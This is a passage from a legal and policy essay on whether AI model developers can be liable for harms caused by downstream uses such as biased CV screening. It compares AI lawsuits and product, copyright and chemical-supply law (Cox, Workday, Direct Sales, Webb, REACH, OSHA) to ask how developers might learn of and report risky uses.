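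The common summary is that the kind of harm must be foreseeable but the path to it need not be. This is accurate for breach but only partly accurate for duty and proximate cause. Even where it holds, showing that the kind of harm was foreseeable is not enough to win the case. The applicant must also show that the developer skipped a reasonable precaution, which depends partly on how often the harm occurs.

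### Makers of components

The wheel that collapsed in MacPherson came from another manufacturer. Cardozo held Buick responsible for failing to inspect it, and left open whether the wheel's maker could be liable too. Later US courts, often in cases about implants, chemicals and other materials, settled on two main grounds for holding a component maker liable. Either a defect in the component caused the harm, or the component's maker substantially participated in integrating it into a product and the integration made the product defective.

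If a model gives different scores to CVs that are identical except for the name, and does so under almost any instruction, the applicant's lawyer could argue that the model itself is defective. If the difference appears only when the recruitment firm leaves the names in and asks for a single number, the developer has a decent argument that the firm designed a defective product from a sound component. The rule about participation also gives developers a reason not to help the firm write its instruction. Sending engineers to help makes a better product more likely, but it also makes the developer more likely to be liable.

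Foreseeability matters less in product liability than in negligence, which is one reason Abungu chose to write about negligence. But it still matters, because claims about a product's design or missing warnings usually concern foreseeable risks.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers software, including software used over the internet, and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Even a careful manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product. A component's maker is also liable if its component made the product defective and the product's manufacturer built it in or agreed to its inclusion. The component's maker can be liable without knowing that the product exists. The directive has no exemption like Colorado's for component makers without actual knowledge, but a component maker isn't liable if the defect comes from the design of the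 finished product.

A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, the other products people can be expected to use with it, and its ability to keep learning after release. A developer may generally defend itself by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defense is judged objectively, so it fails if the developer could have found the problem with a standard test but never ran it.

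The directive doesn't help the applicant who scored 5, though, because discrimination alone doesn't give rise to a claim. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost private data. A patient who gets sicker because a defective medical tool sent her home could sue the toolmaker and perhaps the model's developer. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so if a company builds such a model into a paid product, that company may be the only one an injured person can sue.

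### Knowing that some customers will break the law

Secondary liability makes one party legally responsible for another's unlawful act. US copyright law has the clearest rules on how it applies to technologies with many uses. In Sony v. Universal (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder because some buyers copied films illegally. The Supreme Court held that Sony could lawfully sell the recorder because it was capable of substantial lawful uses, such as recording a programme to watch later. The fact that Sony should have known some customers would infringe was not enough to make it liable.

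In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court extended this protection to a company with far more specific knowledge. Cox sells internet access to about six million subscribers. In roughly two years, a firm working for the music industry sent it 163,148 notices identifying accounts that people had used to share music illegally. By the music companies' count, Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement in that period, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox answered that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

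The Court reversed the finding of liability in March 2026. It held that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement, for example by advertising it, or that the service was tailored to infringement, meaning it had no substantial lawful use. Knowing about the infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough.

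All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, objected to allowing only these two ways to prove intent. She would also have considered the general law of aiding and abetting, as the Court had in two recent cases. In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), victims of a terrorist attack argued that social media platforms had knowingly hosted and recommended the Islamic State's propaganda. The Court rejected the claim because the platforms hadn't given this content special treatment or consciously taken part in the attack. In Smith & Wesson v. Mexico (2025), the Court had little doubt that gun makers knew some dealers sold guns illegally, but found no plausible claim that the makers had tried to help those sales succeed.

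Suppose a developer's records show that one in fifty of its hiring customers discriminates unlawfully. The developer knows the kind of use and the rate of violation, which is probably more than any developer knows now. It still hasn't tried to make the discrimination succeed, so on the reasoning in Smith & Wesson it isn't an accomplice. Its position would be different if it advertised the model as a way to avoid hiring older people. Sotomayor adds an intermediate case, in which someone hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody. The law can treat that person as having intended the shooting. A developer is fairly close to that case if it knows that a particular employer is using its model to reject everyone over forty and keeps serving that employer.

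The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) concludes that the *Cox* decision will generally make it harder to hold AI companies liable for their users' infringement. Copyright owners can still claim vicarious liability, which applies when a company profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to supervise. An appeals court had cleared Cox of vicarious liability because its subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online. Many AI developers charge API customers by the amount of text, so they earn more from each infringing request, and they can refuse individual requests. A copyright owner could argue that this makes a developer vicariously liable, although the developer would reply that it charges the same price for lawful text.

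Grimmelmann and Widder ask why harmless uses should excuse harmful ones, and the question fits these cases rather well. The lawful uses of a video recorder don't help a copyright owner whose film is pirated. The excuse seems fair in Sony's case because the company couldn't see how each machine was used after selling it. Cox had a continuing relationship with its customers but could see little of what they did, while an API developer may have the text its users send and receive. The Court's test protects all three equally as long as they don't encourage infringement and their products have substantial lawful uses. Grimmelmann and Widder's approach of weighing several factors could distinguish these cases, but it would make the outcome harder to predict.

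### What courts have decided about AI companies

Cox is a ruling on copyright law and doesn't settle claims of discrimination or personal injury. The best-known AI rulings on discrimination, personal injury and defamation from 2024 to 2026 mostly concern companies that sold a finished product.

| Case | Defendant | What it supplied | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobley v. Workday | Workday | Finished hiring software | Main claims continue, no ruling on the merits |
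| Walters v. OpenAI | OpenAI | Its own model in its own chatbot | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Character Technologies | Its own model in its own app | Most claims survived, then a settlement |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Google | Allegedly, technology behind another company's app | Main claims survived, then a settlement |

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday but none of the employers. In July 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let part of the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, continue. Federal discrimination law covers an employer's "agent", and the court held that a software company can be one if employers delegate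 one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants. The maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants by age is not an agent, because the spreadsheet isn't involved in deciding whom to hire.

The surviving claims were for disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. Mobley has to show a significant disparity, a specific practice and a causal link between them, but he doesn't have to show that Workday foresaw anything. His claim of intentional discrimination failed because being aware of unequal effects isn't the same as intending them. His claim under California law that Workday had aided discrimination by employers also failed, because he hadn't alleged that any particular employer discriminated or that Workday knew of it. Whether the developer counts as an agent may matter more to a rejected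 applicant than what it could have foreseen.

The case has since grown. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) reports that in May 2025 the court let applicants over forty pursue their age claims in a group action, which covers a period when Workday processed about 1.1 billion applications. *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (Fellows, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the court rejected most of Workday's objections to newly amended claims, and that a final decision on the merits is still far off.

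The recruitment-software firm in the running example is in much the same position as Workday. It is harder to say whether the developer of the underlying model is also the employer's agent. Chang argues that the publisher of an open-weight model isn't, because the employer never delegated anything to it. None of the rulings Chang discusses adopts this argument, but it seems right for a model that an employer downloads and runs itself. An API developer has a contract with the recruitment firm, though not with the employer, and its model, unlike a spreadsheet, forms its own criteria for a good CV. California's regulations of October 2025 define an agent as someone who acts for an employer "directly or indirectly", and an applicant's lawyer would surely emphasise "indirectly". The developer's best answer is that it agreed only to supply text, not to select employees.

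Chang would decide hard cases by how much weight recruiters give the software's output. The supplier is an agent if recruiters almost never override its recommendations, but not if they treat them as one input among several. This sensibly describes who really decides, but it would be uncomfortable for a developer two steps up the chain, whose legal status would depend on the habits of recruiters it can't observe.

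In Walters, a journalist questioned ChatGPT and it produced a false statement about a man. The journalist recognised within about an hour and a half that the statement was false. Chang treats the case as the opposite of Mobley because the journalist wrote the prompt and judged the answer himself, a check that an applicant rejected by software at night does not get.

In Garcia, a mother sued Google and the maker of the Character.AI app after her 14-year-old child died by suicide following long conversations with one of the app's chatbots. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed most of her claims to continue. It treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Abungu cites the ruling as one sign that courts are increasingly willing to treat AI systems as products. The court also accepted for the time being that releasing the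 app had created a foreseeable risk. It let her pursue Google as a component maker, based on her allegation that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. She could also pursue Google for aiding and abetting, based on her allegation that it actually knew of the danger. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so these allegations will not go before a jury.

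Of the four defendants, only Google was upstream of another company's product. Its ties to that company were unusually close, because the app's founders had worked on the technology at Google and later returned there. None of these rulings establishes what duties a developer has when a recruitment firm it has never heard of opens an API account.

### Whether the law rewards looking

Abungu expects developers to argue that a harm was unforeseeable because the model caused it in a new or obscure way. He thinks courts should reject this argument because developers chose to build opaque, autonomous systems for their performance when they could have used simpler methods that people can follow, such as decision trees. In states where foreseeability still limits duty, he therefore thinks judges should accept broad categories of harm as foreseeable, such as physical injury from an autonomous agent's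 malfunction or misuse. Juries would still consider the specific facts when deciding breach and proximate cause.

Abungu's argument about choice proves less than he wants. A decision tree can't write a discharge summary or read CVs in every format, so the alternative to an opaque general-purpose model is often no general-purpose model at all. Choosing to build an opaque model may therefore be reasonable. But his conclusion doesn't depend on the claim that opacity was avoidable. A developer that knows its model sometimes behaves in surprising ways can foresee surprises as a category, and can take precautions without predicting each one. Under his broad categories, plaintiffs could very easily establish a duty of care for the injuries he discusses. That is tolerable because they would still have to prove that the developer was careless.

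In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane is more concerned with incentives. Ordinary people can't reliably predict how a model will behave, because it fails in ways that a person wouldn't. Its creators could predict much more if they spent time and money on testing, but they currently have the least reason to do so. Rane wants regulators to require that models be tested and the results published, and wants courts to base responsibility on what each party knew or could have found out.

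Ramakrishnan concludes that liability can itself discourage developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find. In theory, negligence shouldn't do this, because it covers what a developer ought to have known. In practice, a plaintiff needs evidence, and an internal report showing that certain names lower CV scores is excellent evidence. Without one, the plaintiff has to hire experts to prove what a test would have shown. The incentive not to investigate is stronger where the law requires actual knowledge, as with the aiding claims in Mobley and Garcia, because the report could be the plaintiff's only proof of that knowledge.

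Ramakrishnan still defends negligence as the main basis for liability, but wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' investigations before harm occurs. He also proposes that when a model plainly malfunctions, or behaves much like someone committing a crime, the injured person should reach a jury without further proof of carelessness. Internal reports would then be less decisive, so testing would be somewhat less risky for the developer. The proposal would do little in hiring cases, because a score of 5 doesn't look like a malfunction and the problem shows only when somebody compares the scores of many similar CVs.

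Rane would let a developer rebut a presumption against it by showing that independent testers had tried the model on a representative sample of its actual uses. That is a good standard for a company that runs its own app, but a developer that sells through cloud companies or releases open weights lacks the records needed to draw such a sample. It could still have testers check how the model scores CVs under a range of plausible instructions, and a court that wants developers to look for problems should give it some credit for doing so.

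## Precedents from dual-use chemicals

A chemical supplier may sell the same material to a paint factory, a farm and a maker of medical devices without seeing what any of them does with it. Most customers use it lawfully, some use it carelessly, and a very few use it to commit crimes. Courts have mostly not held suppliers responsible for what their customers do. Regulators have asked more of suppliers, but they have also required customers to share what they know. AI laws have barely begun to require this of customers.

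### Fertiliser makers after two bombings

In 1993, terrorists exploded a bomb made partly from fertiliser under the World Trade Center in New York and killed six people. Two years later, another fertiliser bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168. The Port Authority, which owned the World Trade Center, and victims of the Oklahoma City bombing each sued the companies they said had made the fertiliser. Judges dismissed both suits before trial, even though at that stage they had to assume that the alleged facts were true.

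Those facts were fairly strong. The Oklahoma victims alleged that people from the manufacturer's corporate group had attended a trade symposium in the early 1970s where a speaker warned of malicious use. The Port Authority pointed to a bombing at the University of Wisconsin decades earlier, to attacks abroad, and to a process for making the fertiliser impossible to detonate, which anyone had been free to use since 1985. Several European countries had already restricted such fertilisers, and Peru had banned their sale in 1992.

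In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives USA, Inc.* (1996), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma accepted that a fertiliser manufacturer could foresee that criminals might try to bomb something in the United States with its product, but held that this was not the level of foreseeability the law requires. In Oklahoma, a later act relieves the original party of responsibility if it was independent of the original act, was enough by itself to cause the harm, and was not reasonably foreseeable. The fertiliser came from a Kansas farm co-operative that sold mainly to farmers, so nothing about such a sale suggested a bomb. A federal appeals court agreed in 1998.

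In *Port Authority of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp.* (1999), the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, went further and held that the makers owed the Port Authority no duty. Their product was safe as a fertiliser and became dangerous only after somebody altered it for an entirely different purpose. The court considered New York law, under which a manufacturer has no duty to prevent such an alteration, however foreseeable, and New Jersey law, under which a manufacturer may be responsible for misuse that the industry's general experience would lead it to expect. The court held that knowledge of earlier bombings showed only that these particular companies had foreseen the danger "subjectively", and that was not enough to create a duty.

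This last step is hard to accept, because earlier bombings, laws passed in response to them and a patent for preventing them are surely part of an industry's general experience. The court's better argument was that attacks were rare. It mentioned one accident fifty years earlier, one attack in the country almost thirty years earlier and scattered attacks elsewhere, which is very few for a product that farmers buy all the time. It also admitted that whether a duty exists depends on fairness as well as foreseeability, and it left any wider duty to the legislature. European governments had already decided that much the same history justified restrictions.

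An AI developer could rely on these cases if a criminal altered its model and used it for something unrelated to its purpose. The cases would help the developer much less against a claim by the applicant who scored 5. Scoring CVs is ordinary office work, and the employer doesn't have to alter the model to get a discriminatory result. The fertiliser makers won partly because nobody claimed that their product was unsafe when farmers used it as fertiliser, whereas the applicant would claim that the model is unsafe in normal use.

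### What a sales record can prove

Suppliers can't always say that they knew nothing about a particular buyer. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the defendants sold sugar, yeast and cans, some of which ended up in illegal distilleries. A jury had convicted five of them of conspiracy. Some had sold or bought far more sugar while the distilleries were running, and one had refused to give a distiller credit because the man's business was "too risky". The Court accepted that the evidence might show that the sellers knew about the illegal distilling, but it ruled for them because knowing what a buyer would do with the sugar didn't mean they knew of a conspiracy or had joined one.

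Three years later, in *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a mail-order drug wholesaler that had sold morphine to a doctor in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people. According to the evidence, an average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. This one bought 79,000 tablets of twice that strength in a little over two years, roughly 180 times the morphine an average doctor would have needed. In 1936, the federal narcotics bureau had warned the company that doctors with drug convictions were using it as a source. About 27% of the 204 convicted doctors were its customers, although doctors could choose among more than 1,350 wholesalers. The company kept advertising discounts for large orders. Once, when the doctor ordered slightly more than 1,000 tablets on one form, the company advised him to put the extra ones on a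 separate form.

The Court distinguished the two cases mainly by the type of goods. Anyone could buy sugar, so a large order or an aggressive sales campaign proved little. Morphine was so tightly restricted that the same facts could prove the seller knew the buyer was breaking the law. To establish conspiracy, the prosecution also had to show that the seller meant to help. The discounts were important evidence of this, because promotion could hardly increase lawful demand for morphine. In a footnote, the Court left fairly broad room for a seller to avoid liability if it knows of the buyer's wrongdoing but does nothing to stimulate the purchases. That resembles the rule the Court applied to Cox in 2026.

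The wholesaler's records were so damaging because everybody knew roughly how much morphine a lawful doctor needs. A developer that sells API access has more detailed records than the wholesaler did, but no such baseline. An employer that discriminates and one that doesn't may each send 400 CVs in an afternoon with the same instruction, so traffic volume is almost no evidence of whether the screening is lawful. The text of the requests is sometimes better evidence, for example if it includes an instruction to mark down anyone who graduated before 1990. A warning from outside could also be evidence. If a civil rights agency told the developer that a named customer was discriminating, and the developer's sales staff then offered that customer a volume discount, the developer would look much more like the drug wholesaler than like the sugar merchants.

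Dutch courts convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat in a much graver case of knowing supply. According to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*, he bought an industrial chemical in the United States and Japan from 1984 to 1988 and resold it through several companies. Iraq used it to make poison gas. JURIST's *Netherlands high court upholds conviction of Saddam chemical weapons supplier* (2009) puts the amount at 1,100 tons. In 2005 the District Court of The Hague sentenced him to 15 years in prison for complicity in war crimes. According to the International Crimes Database, the court acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the prosecution had not proved that he knew at the time that Iraq would use the chemical to destroy the Kurdish population.

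On appeal, the judges increased van Anraat's sentence to 17 years. According to *Genocide v. war crimes in the Van Anraat appeal*, they found that he knew Iraq could and would use the weapons against its enemies. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2009. The same sales made him an accomplice to war crimes but not to genocide, because the courts asked what he knew about each. Similarly, a developer may know that a customer screens job applicants without knowing that the customer discriminates. Dawn's *Dutchman jailed for selling chemicals to Iraq* adds that the presiding judge at the first trial refused to let van Anraat argue that the attacks would have happened without him. Developers sometimes say that a banned customer would just switch to a competitor's model, but this is no better as a defence for a supplier that knows what its customer is doing.

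### Teflon in jaw implants

In the 1980s, a small Texas company called Vitek made jaw-joint implants that contained Teflon, a plastic made by DuPont. Many of the implants broke down in patients' jaws and damaged the bone. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont instead, although each implant contained only a few cents' worth of Teflon.

DuPont could foresee how Vitek would use its Teflon because it knew what Vitek was making. It had told Vitek that it produced Teflon for industrial purposes and that Vitek must rely on its own medical judgement. Courts generally ruled for DuPont because Teflon had many safe uses, Vitek had designed the implant, and a supplier would need medical expertise to second-guess such a design. But defending the lawsuits cost DuPont millions of dollars a year, far more than it could ever earn from implant makers. DuPont and some other suppliers stopped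 selling materials for permanent implants, and patients' groups and device makers began to worry about shortages.

Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. A company that supplies a raw material or component for an implant can have a lawsuit against it dismissed early unless it also made or sold the implant, or its material failed to meet contract specifications. After deciding the case against the implant's maker, a court can bring the supplier back in if there is evidence that the supplier's own negligence or intentional wrong caused the harm. The Act has no test for whether the supplier could foresee the use. Congress removed most of the legal consequences of suppliers' knowledge because they had become a burden on patients who needed implants.

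Developers could similarly argue that if one lawsuit over hiring can cost more than they earn from all recruitment-software firms, they may forbid hiring uses altogether, and employers who would have used a well-tested model will use a worse one. This could happen, but the Act's solution depends on contracts that specify properties a laboratory can check, such as a plastic's purity and strength. Ordinary contracts for API access don't specify how far a model's scores may differ when only the name on a CV changes, so a law that protected every developer whose model met its specification would protect developers from almost everything. Such a law would make more sense if contracts first had to include a limit on those differences.

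### When a supplier may rely on its customer

California courts use a "bulk supplier" rule that reaches a similar result without a statute. In one case, recipients of breast implants sued a company that had sold silicone to the implants' maker. The court held that such a supplier has no duty to the final consumers if four conditions are met:

- the material isn't inherently dangerous
- the supplier sells it in bulk to a sophisticated buyer
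- the buyer changes it substantially while making the finished product
- the supplier plays only a limited role in creating that product

The silicone supplier won even though it knew about the implants. The developer behind the recruitment tool would probably meet the last condition, and could argue about the first two. The third is a problem because the recruitment firm adds an instruction and some software around the model but doesn't change the model itself. According to legal commentary on the rule, a basic material such as sand can't be defectively designed. But a model's developer chose its training data, its training methods and when to stop training, so the comparison with sand doesn't help developers much.

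*Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016), a Supreme Court of California case, concerned asbestos, which *is* inherently dangerous. William Webb worked in a warehouse between 1969 and 1979 and handled asbestos cement pipes. In 2011, doctors diagnosed him with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. He sued Special Electric, which had brokered sales of asbestos to the pipes' maker, Johns-Manville. The asbestos was crocidolite, the most toxic kind. A jury assigned 49% of the fault to Johns-Manville and 18% to Special Electric. The trial judge overturned the verdict against Special Electric, reasoning that the company didn't need to warn such an expert buyer.

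The Supreme Court restored the verdict and used the case to define the "sophisticated intermediary" doctrine. A supplier must warn everyone who will foreseeably encounter its material about risks that it knows or could know from the available science. To meet this duty without warning them directly, it must prove that it either warned its immediate customer adequately or knew that the customer was aware, or should have been aware, of the specific danger. It must also prove that it actually and reasonably relied on the customer to pass the warning on.

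Whether a supplier can reasonably rely on its customer to pass on a warning depends on how grave the risk is, how likely the customer is to do so, and whether the supplier could have warned people itself. The court noted that a manufacturer may have a financial reason to keep quiet about a dangerous ingredient. A supplier may generally assume that its customers obey the law, including their own duty to warn, unless it knows facts that suggest otherwise.

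Special Electric failed on both points. Johns-Manville had mined and studied asbestos for decades, but nobody showed that it knew how much more dangerous crocidolite was than other types of asbestos. A Special Electric salesman had apparently been telling customers that crocidolite was safer. There was also no evidence that Special Electric had relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone.

A recruitment-software firm is rather like Johns-Manville. It may know a great deal about hiring, and know that language models can be biased, yet not know that this model gives lower scores to certain names when prompted for a single number. Under *Webb*'s reasoning, the firm's general sophistication wouldn't excuse the developer from telling it about that specific problem. The developer should also consider whether a firm that advertises fair, automatic screening will pass the warning on to employers. The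 doctrine developed in cases of physical injury, so it wouldn't by itself give the rejected applicant a claim, but it describes fairly well what a conscientious developer would do. Unlike Colorado's duty to disclose known risks, the doctrine also covers risks that a supplier could have known about.

Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye agreed with the outcome but objected that a supplier shouldn't be allowed simply to assume its customer knows of a danger, since adding a warning to a sales contract costs almost nothing. She also questioned the majority's remark that raw-material suppliers probably can't identify the final users, writing in 2016 that information technology may let suppliers learn how customers use their materials and who is exposed. This argument is much easier to make about a company that runs its product on its own servers.

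### REACH and the customer with a different use

The court cases are about who pays after something has gone wrong. REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, adopted in 2006, is designed to get the relevant facts to the right company beforehand, without requiring suppliers to guess every use.

A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year normally has to register it with the European Chemicals Agency. From ten tonnes a year, it must also assess the substance's safety. If the substance is hazardous, the company assesses each "identified use", meaning one that a company in the supply chain intends, or that a direct customer has reported to it in writing. For every such use the supplier writes an exposure scenario, which sets out the conditions under which people can use the substance safely: how much of it, for how long, with what ventilation and protective clothing.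 For many hazards the supplier compares two numbers:

risk ratio = estimated exposure ÷ highest exposure considered safe

Suppose workers can safely breathe air containing 5 milligrams of a solvent per cubic metre. If brushing it onto wood exposes them to 2 milligrams, the ratio of exposure to the safe level is 0.4 and the use is acceptable. If another customer sprays the solvent and its workers are exposed to 10 milligrams, the ratio is 2, and that customer needs better ventilation or masks. The supplier attaches the scenarios to the safety data sheet, which informs customers about hazards, safe handling and any uses the supplier advises against.

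An exposure scenario closely resembles a conditional risk statement for a model. The supplier describes what happens if somebody sprays the chemical under certain conditions, without estimating how many customers spray it and how many use a brush. The customer, which knows its own workshop, checks whether it meets those conditions.

A customer whose use falls outside the scenarios has several options:

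- It can describe the use to the supplier in writing and ask for an assessment. The supplier must respond within a month or by the next delivery, whichever is later. If it can't support the use for health or environmental reasons, it has to explain this in writing to both the customer and the agency.
- It can change its working methods to fit the existing scenario.
- It can buy from a supplier whose scenario does cover the use.
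- It can assess the use itself and report it to the agency. A customer that wants to keep its use secret from the supplier may prefer this.

A customer may describe its use to the supplier but doesn't have to. It generally can't carry on without doing so, though there are exceptions, such as one that spares users of less than a tonne a year from writing their own assessment. A separate article requires anyone in the supply chain who learns of a new hazard to tell the company that supplied the substance. They must also report evidence that the recommended safety measures for an identified use may be inadequate. For example, a workshop that finds its staff getting headaches despite the recommended ventilation must tell its supplier, which must then tell its own supplier.

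The European Chemicals Agency publishes standard categories of activity, such as industrial spraying or application by roller or brush, so one scenario can cover thousands of customers who do roughly the same thing. The system would be unworkable if every workshop needed its own scenario. Trade associations also describe their members' typical uses to suppliers in a standard format.

### "Reasonably foreseen" and "reasonably anticipated" uses

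Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is mainly responsible for foreseeing how chemicals will be used. Since a 2016 amendment, it has had to evaluate a chemical under its "conditions of use", the circumstances in which its manufacture, use or disposal is "intended, known, or reasonably foreseen". The EPA determines what these circumstances are. According to a Senate committee report on the amendment, they were not supposed to include intentional misuse.

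A company that wants to make a new chemical must notify the EPA at least 90 days beforehand and describe the uses it intends. If the EPA foresees another use that concerns it, it can issue a rule designating that use a "significant new use". Any company that wants to start using the chemical that way must then first notify the EPA and wait for its review. The agency therefore needs to think of the use, but doesn't need to predict whether anyone will adopt it.

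A regulator could adapt this notice requirement to AI quite easily. It could list "rejecting job applicants without human review" as a use that requires notice, without requiring the developer to predict how many employers would do it. The obvious drawback is the ninety-day delay, which may be tolerable for a company that spends years building a chemical plant but is long for one that can write a screening tool in a week.

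The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in the US, makes suppliers responsible for foreseeing hazards. Its hazard communication standard requires chemical manufacturers and importers to classify the hazards of their products and write safety data sheets. In 2021 OSHA proposed requiring them to include hazards that arise when a chemical changes its physical form or reacts with other chemicals under normal conditions of use. A stone slab, for example, is harmless to the lungs until a worker cuts it and breathes the dust.

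Industry groups objected that manufacturers sell to many customers, often through distributors, and can't know what each one does with a product or mixes it with. Developers of general-purpose models make essentially the same objection. OSHA kept the requirement in its 2024 final rule but limited the reaction hazards it covers to those from "known or reasonably anticipated uses or applications". It explained that manufacturers must consider the uses they know about and those a reasonable manufacturer would anticipate, but don't have to track down every use. OSHA also required this information only on the safety data sheet, to keep labels from becoming too crowded to be useful.

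OSHA's answer seems right, and it applies to models with little change. A manufacturer that advertises a resin to boat builders can't credibly claim it didn't expect people to sand it. Nor can xAI credibly claim it didn't expect résumé screening after listing that use in a court filing. However, the OSHA rule concerns hazards that follow from the chemistry of a use. Once the manufacturer has anticipated that workers will sand the resin, it can work out what the dust does to them. A developer that anticipates résumé screening still has to find out how the model behaves under many different instructions and how the law applies to the result.

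### Banning a purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them as chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, research or medicine, and their types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. Because this definition doesn't depend on a list of substances, it covers even toxic chemicals that nobody has invented yet. The Convention also has lists, but they serve mainly to determine which chemicals governments must declare and inspectors must check.

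Acceptable use policies work in much the same way when they forbid fraud or harassment but allow everything else the model can do. Purpose is a sensible test for deliberate wrongs like these, but it's nearly useless for the recruitment tool, whose purpose is to find good employees. Disparate impact doesn't depend on intention, so a statement of purpose won't reveal it. Quantity doesn't help either, because an employer that doesn't discriminate may need to score just as many CVs as one that does.

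The Convention binds governments, which must enforce it against companies and individuals in their own countries. Suppliers can rarely verify what a buyer intends, so export authorities often require a certificate in which the buyer states what the chemical is for and promises not to pass it on. If the buyer lies, the supplier can produce the certificate and the authorities can prosecute the false statement. API developers could require something similar from customers in heavily regulated fields at almost no expense.

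### Where a model differs from a substance

A solvent catches fire at the same temperature in every factory, so its supplier can measure that temperature once for all customers. REACH still needs exposure scenarios because customers differ in their exposure to the hazard. A model has no comparable fixed property for discrimination. It might treat two CVs alike when asked to list relevant qualifications, but differently when asked for a score from 1 to 10. A developer must therefore measure the hazard and the conditions of use together, which takes more tests and makes each result less general.

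Customers can also change the model. Williams and colleagues point out that fine-tuning may increase risk even when a company has a legitimate reason for it, and may remove safeguards that the original developer trained into the model. Chemical customers also transform materials, but the result is usually recognisably different and has its own hazard classification, whereas a fine-tuned model may keep the original's name and perhaps its documentation. Williams and colleagues also note that the customer may lack the access or information to understand what its changes have done.

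A developer that sells access to a model through an API can change the model after the customer has bought it, whereas a fertiliser company cannot alter what it has already sold. This makes old risk statements less reliable, since a scenario written for March's version may be wrong in April. However, a developer who learns of a problem can sometimes fix it for every customer at once.

The safe limit in a chemical assessment has no good equivalent in discrimination law. US regulators and employers often use the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, and treat a value below 0.8 as a warning sign. If an employer advances 30% of applicants from one group and 50% from another, the ratio is 0.6. Although this resembles the REACH calculation, an employer with a ratio of 0.85 can still break the law, and one with 0.6 may be able to justify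 its screening as necessary for the job. Discrimination law also varies between jurisdictions, unlike a chemical's toxicity. A developer would do better to report how its model's scores differ between groups and leave the legal threshold to the deployer's lawyers.

The biggest difference between chemicals and AI models is the record that sales leave. Chemicals have to be shipped and invoiced, and a person who wants twice as much has to buy twice as much. The prosecution in Direct Sales could therefore count tablets, and REACH can set duties by the tonne. API traffic also leaves a record, often a more detailed one, though a cloud company may hold it instead of the developer. Open weights leave almost no record, and download counts don't show how much a model is used, because one download can be copied and can serve one employer or ten thousand. An open-weight developer therefore knows less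 about its users than the fertiliser makers did, since they knew which co-operatives they supplied. But the developer chooses to release the model this way, and it can test the model on foreseeable uses before the first download.

### What reporting back would look like for models

REACH's division of work still works despite most of these differences, because it doesn't require the supplier to see the use. Suppose the developer publishes a scenario for CV scoring. It has tested a particular instruction on CVs with names and graduation years removed, and with a person reviewing every rejection. It reports how much scores differed between groups and advises against automatic rejection. The recruitment firm compares this scenario with its own product, which leaves names in and lets employers reject everyone below a cut-off.

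Under a REACH-like rule, the firm couldn't ignore the mismatch. It could remove the names and add a human check, ask the developer to test the product's actual set-up, or run the tests itself and notify a regulator. It would probably run its own tests if it had secrets to protect, such as an instruction that competitors would like to copy. An employer that later noticed that hardly any older applicants passed would have to tell the recruitment firm, which would have to tell the developer. The developer might then discover that twelve other firms had reported the same thing.

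This approach would help with the thousands of combinations of uses, set-ups and places that a developer can't test. The developer would begin with a few standard categories, as chemical suppliers do, and add others as customers reported them. It would need enough foresight to write the first scenarios, and customers would then supply much of the knowledge.

The EU's AI Act already provides for part of such a system. Article 26 will require a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk to stop using it and inform its provider and the authorities. The Act doesn't clearly require that provider, here the recruitment firm, to pass the report on to the developer of the underlying model, so the information may not reach the company that could retrain it. The Act also doesn't require a deployer to report an unusual but apparently harmless use so that somebody can test it.

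Reporting uses back to developers would work badly alongside Colorado's 2026 Act. A report from the recruitment firm could end the developer's exemption as a component maker, so the developer would have a reason to make reporting difficult or to state in its contracts that it doesn't want reports. Under REACH, a customer's report of a use gives the supplier more work, but the supplier can't refuse to receive it. A state that wanted developers to learn about uses would need to stop them from refusing reports, or at least provide that a report alone doesn't make the developer liable for past decisions.

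Open-weight models need a different version, because the developer often has no contract with the users and no address to send an updated scenario to. But a user can assess its own use without a supplier's help, and a rule could require an employer that runs a downloaded model to do so before it screens anyone. Large employers might comply, but a small company using a free screening tool from the internet probably wouldn't know about the rule, and the regulator wouldn't know about the company.

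## Experiments on predicting violations from upstream tests

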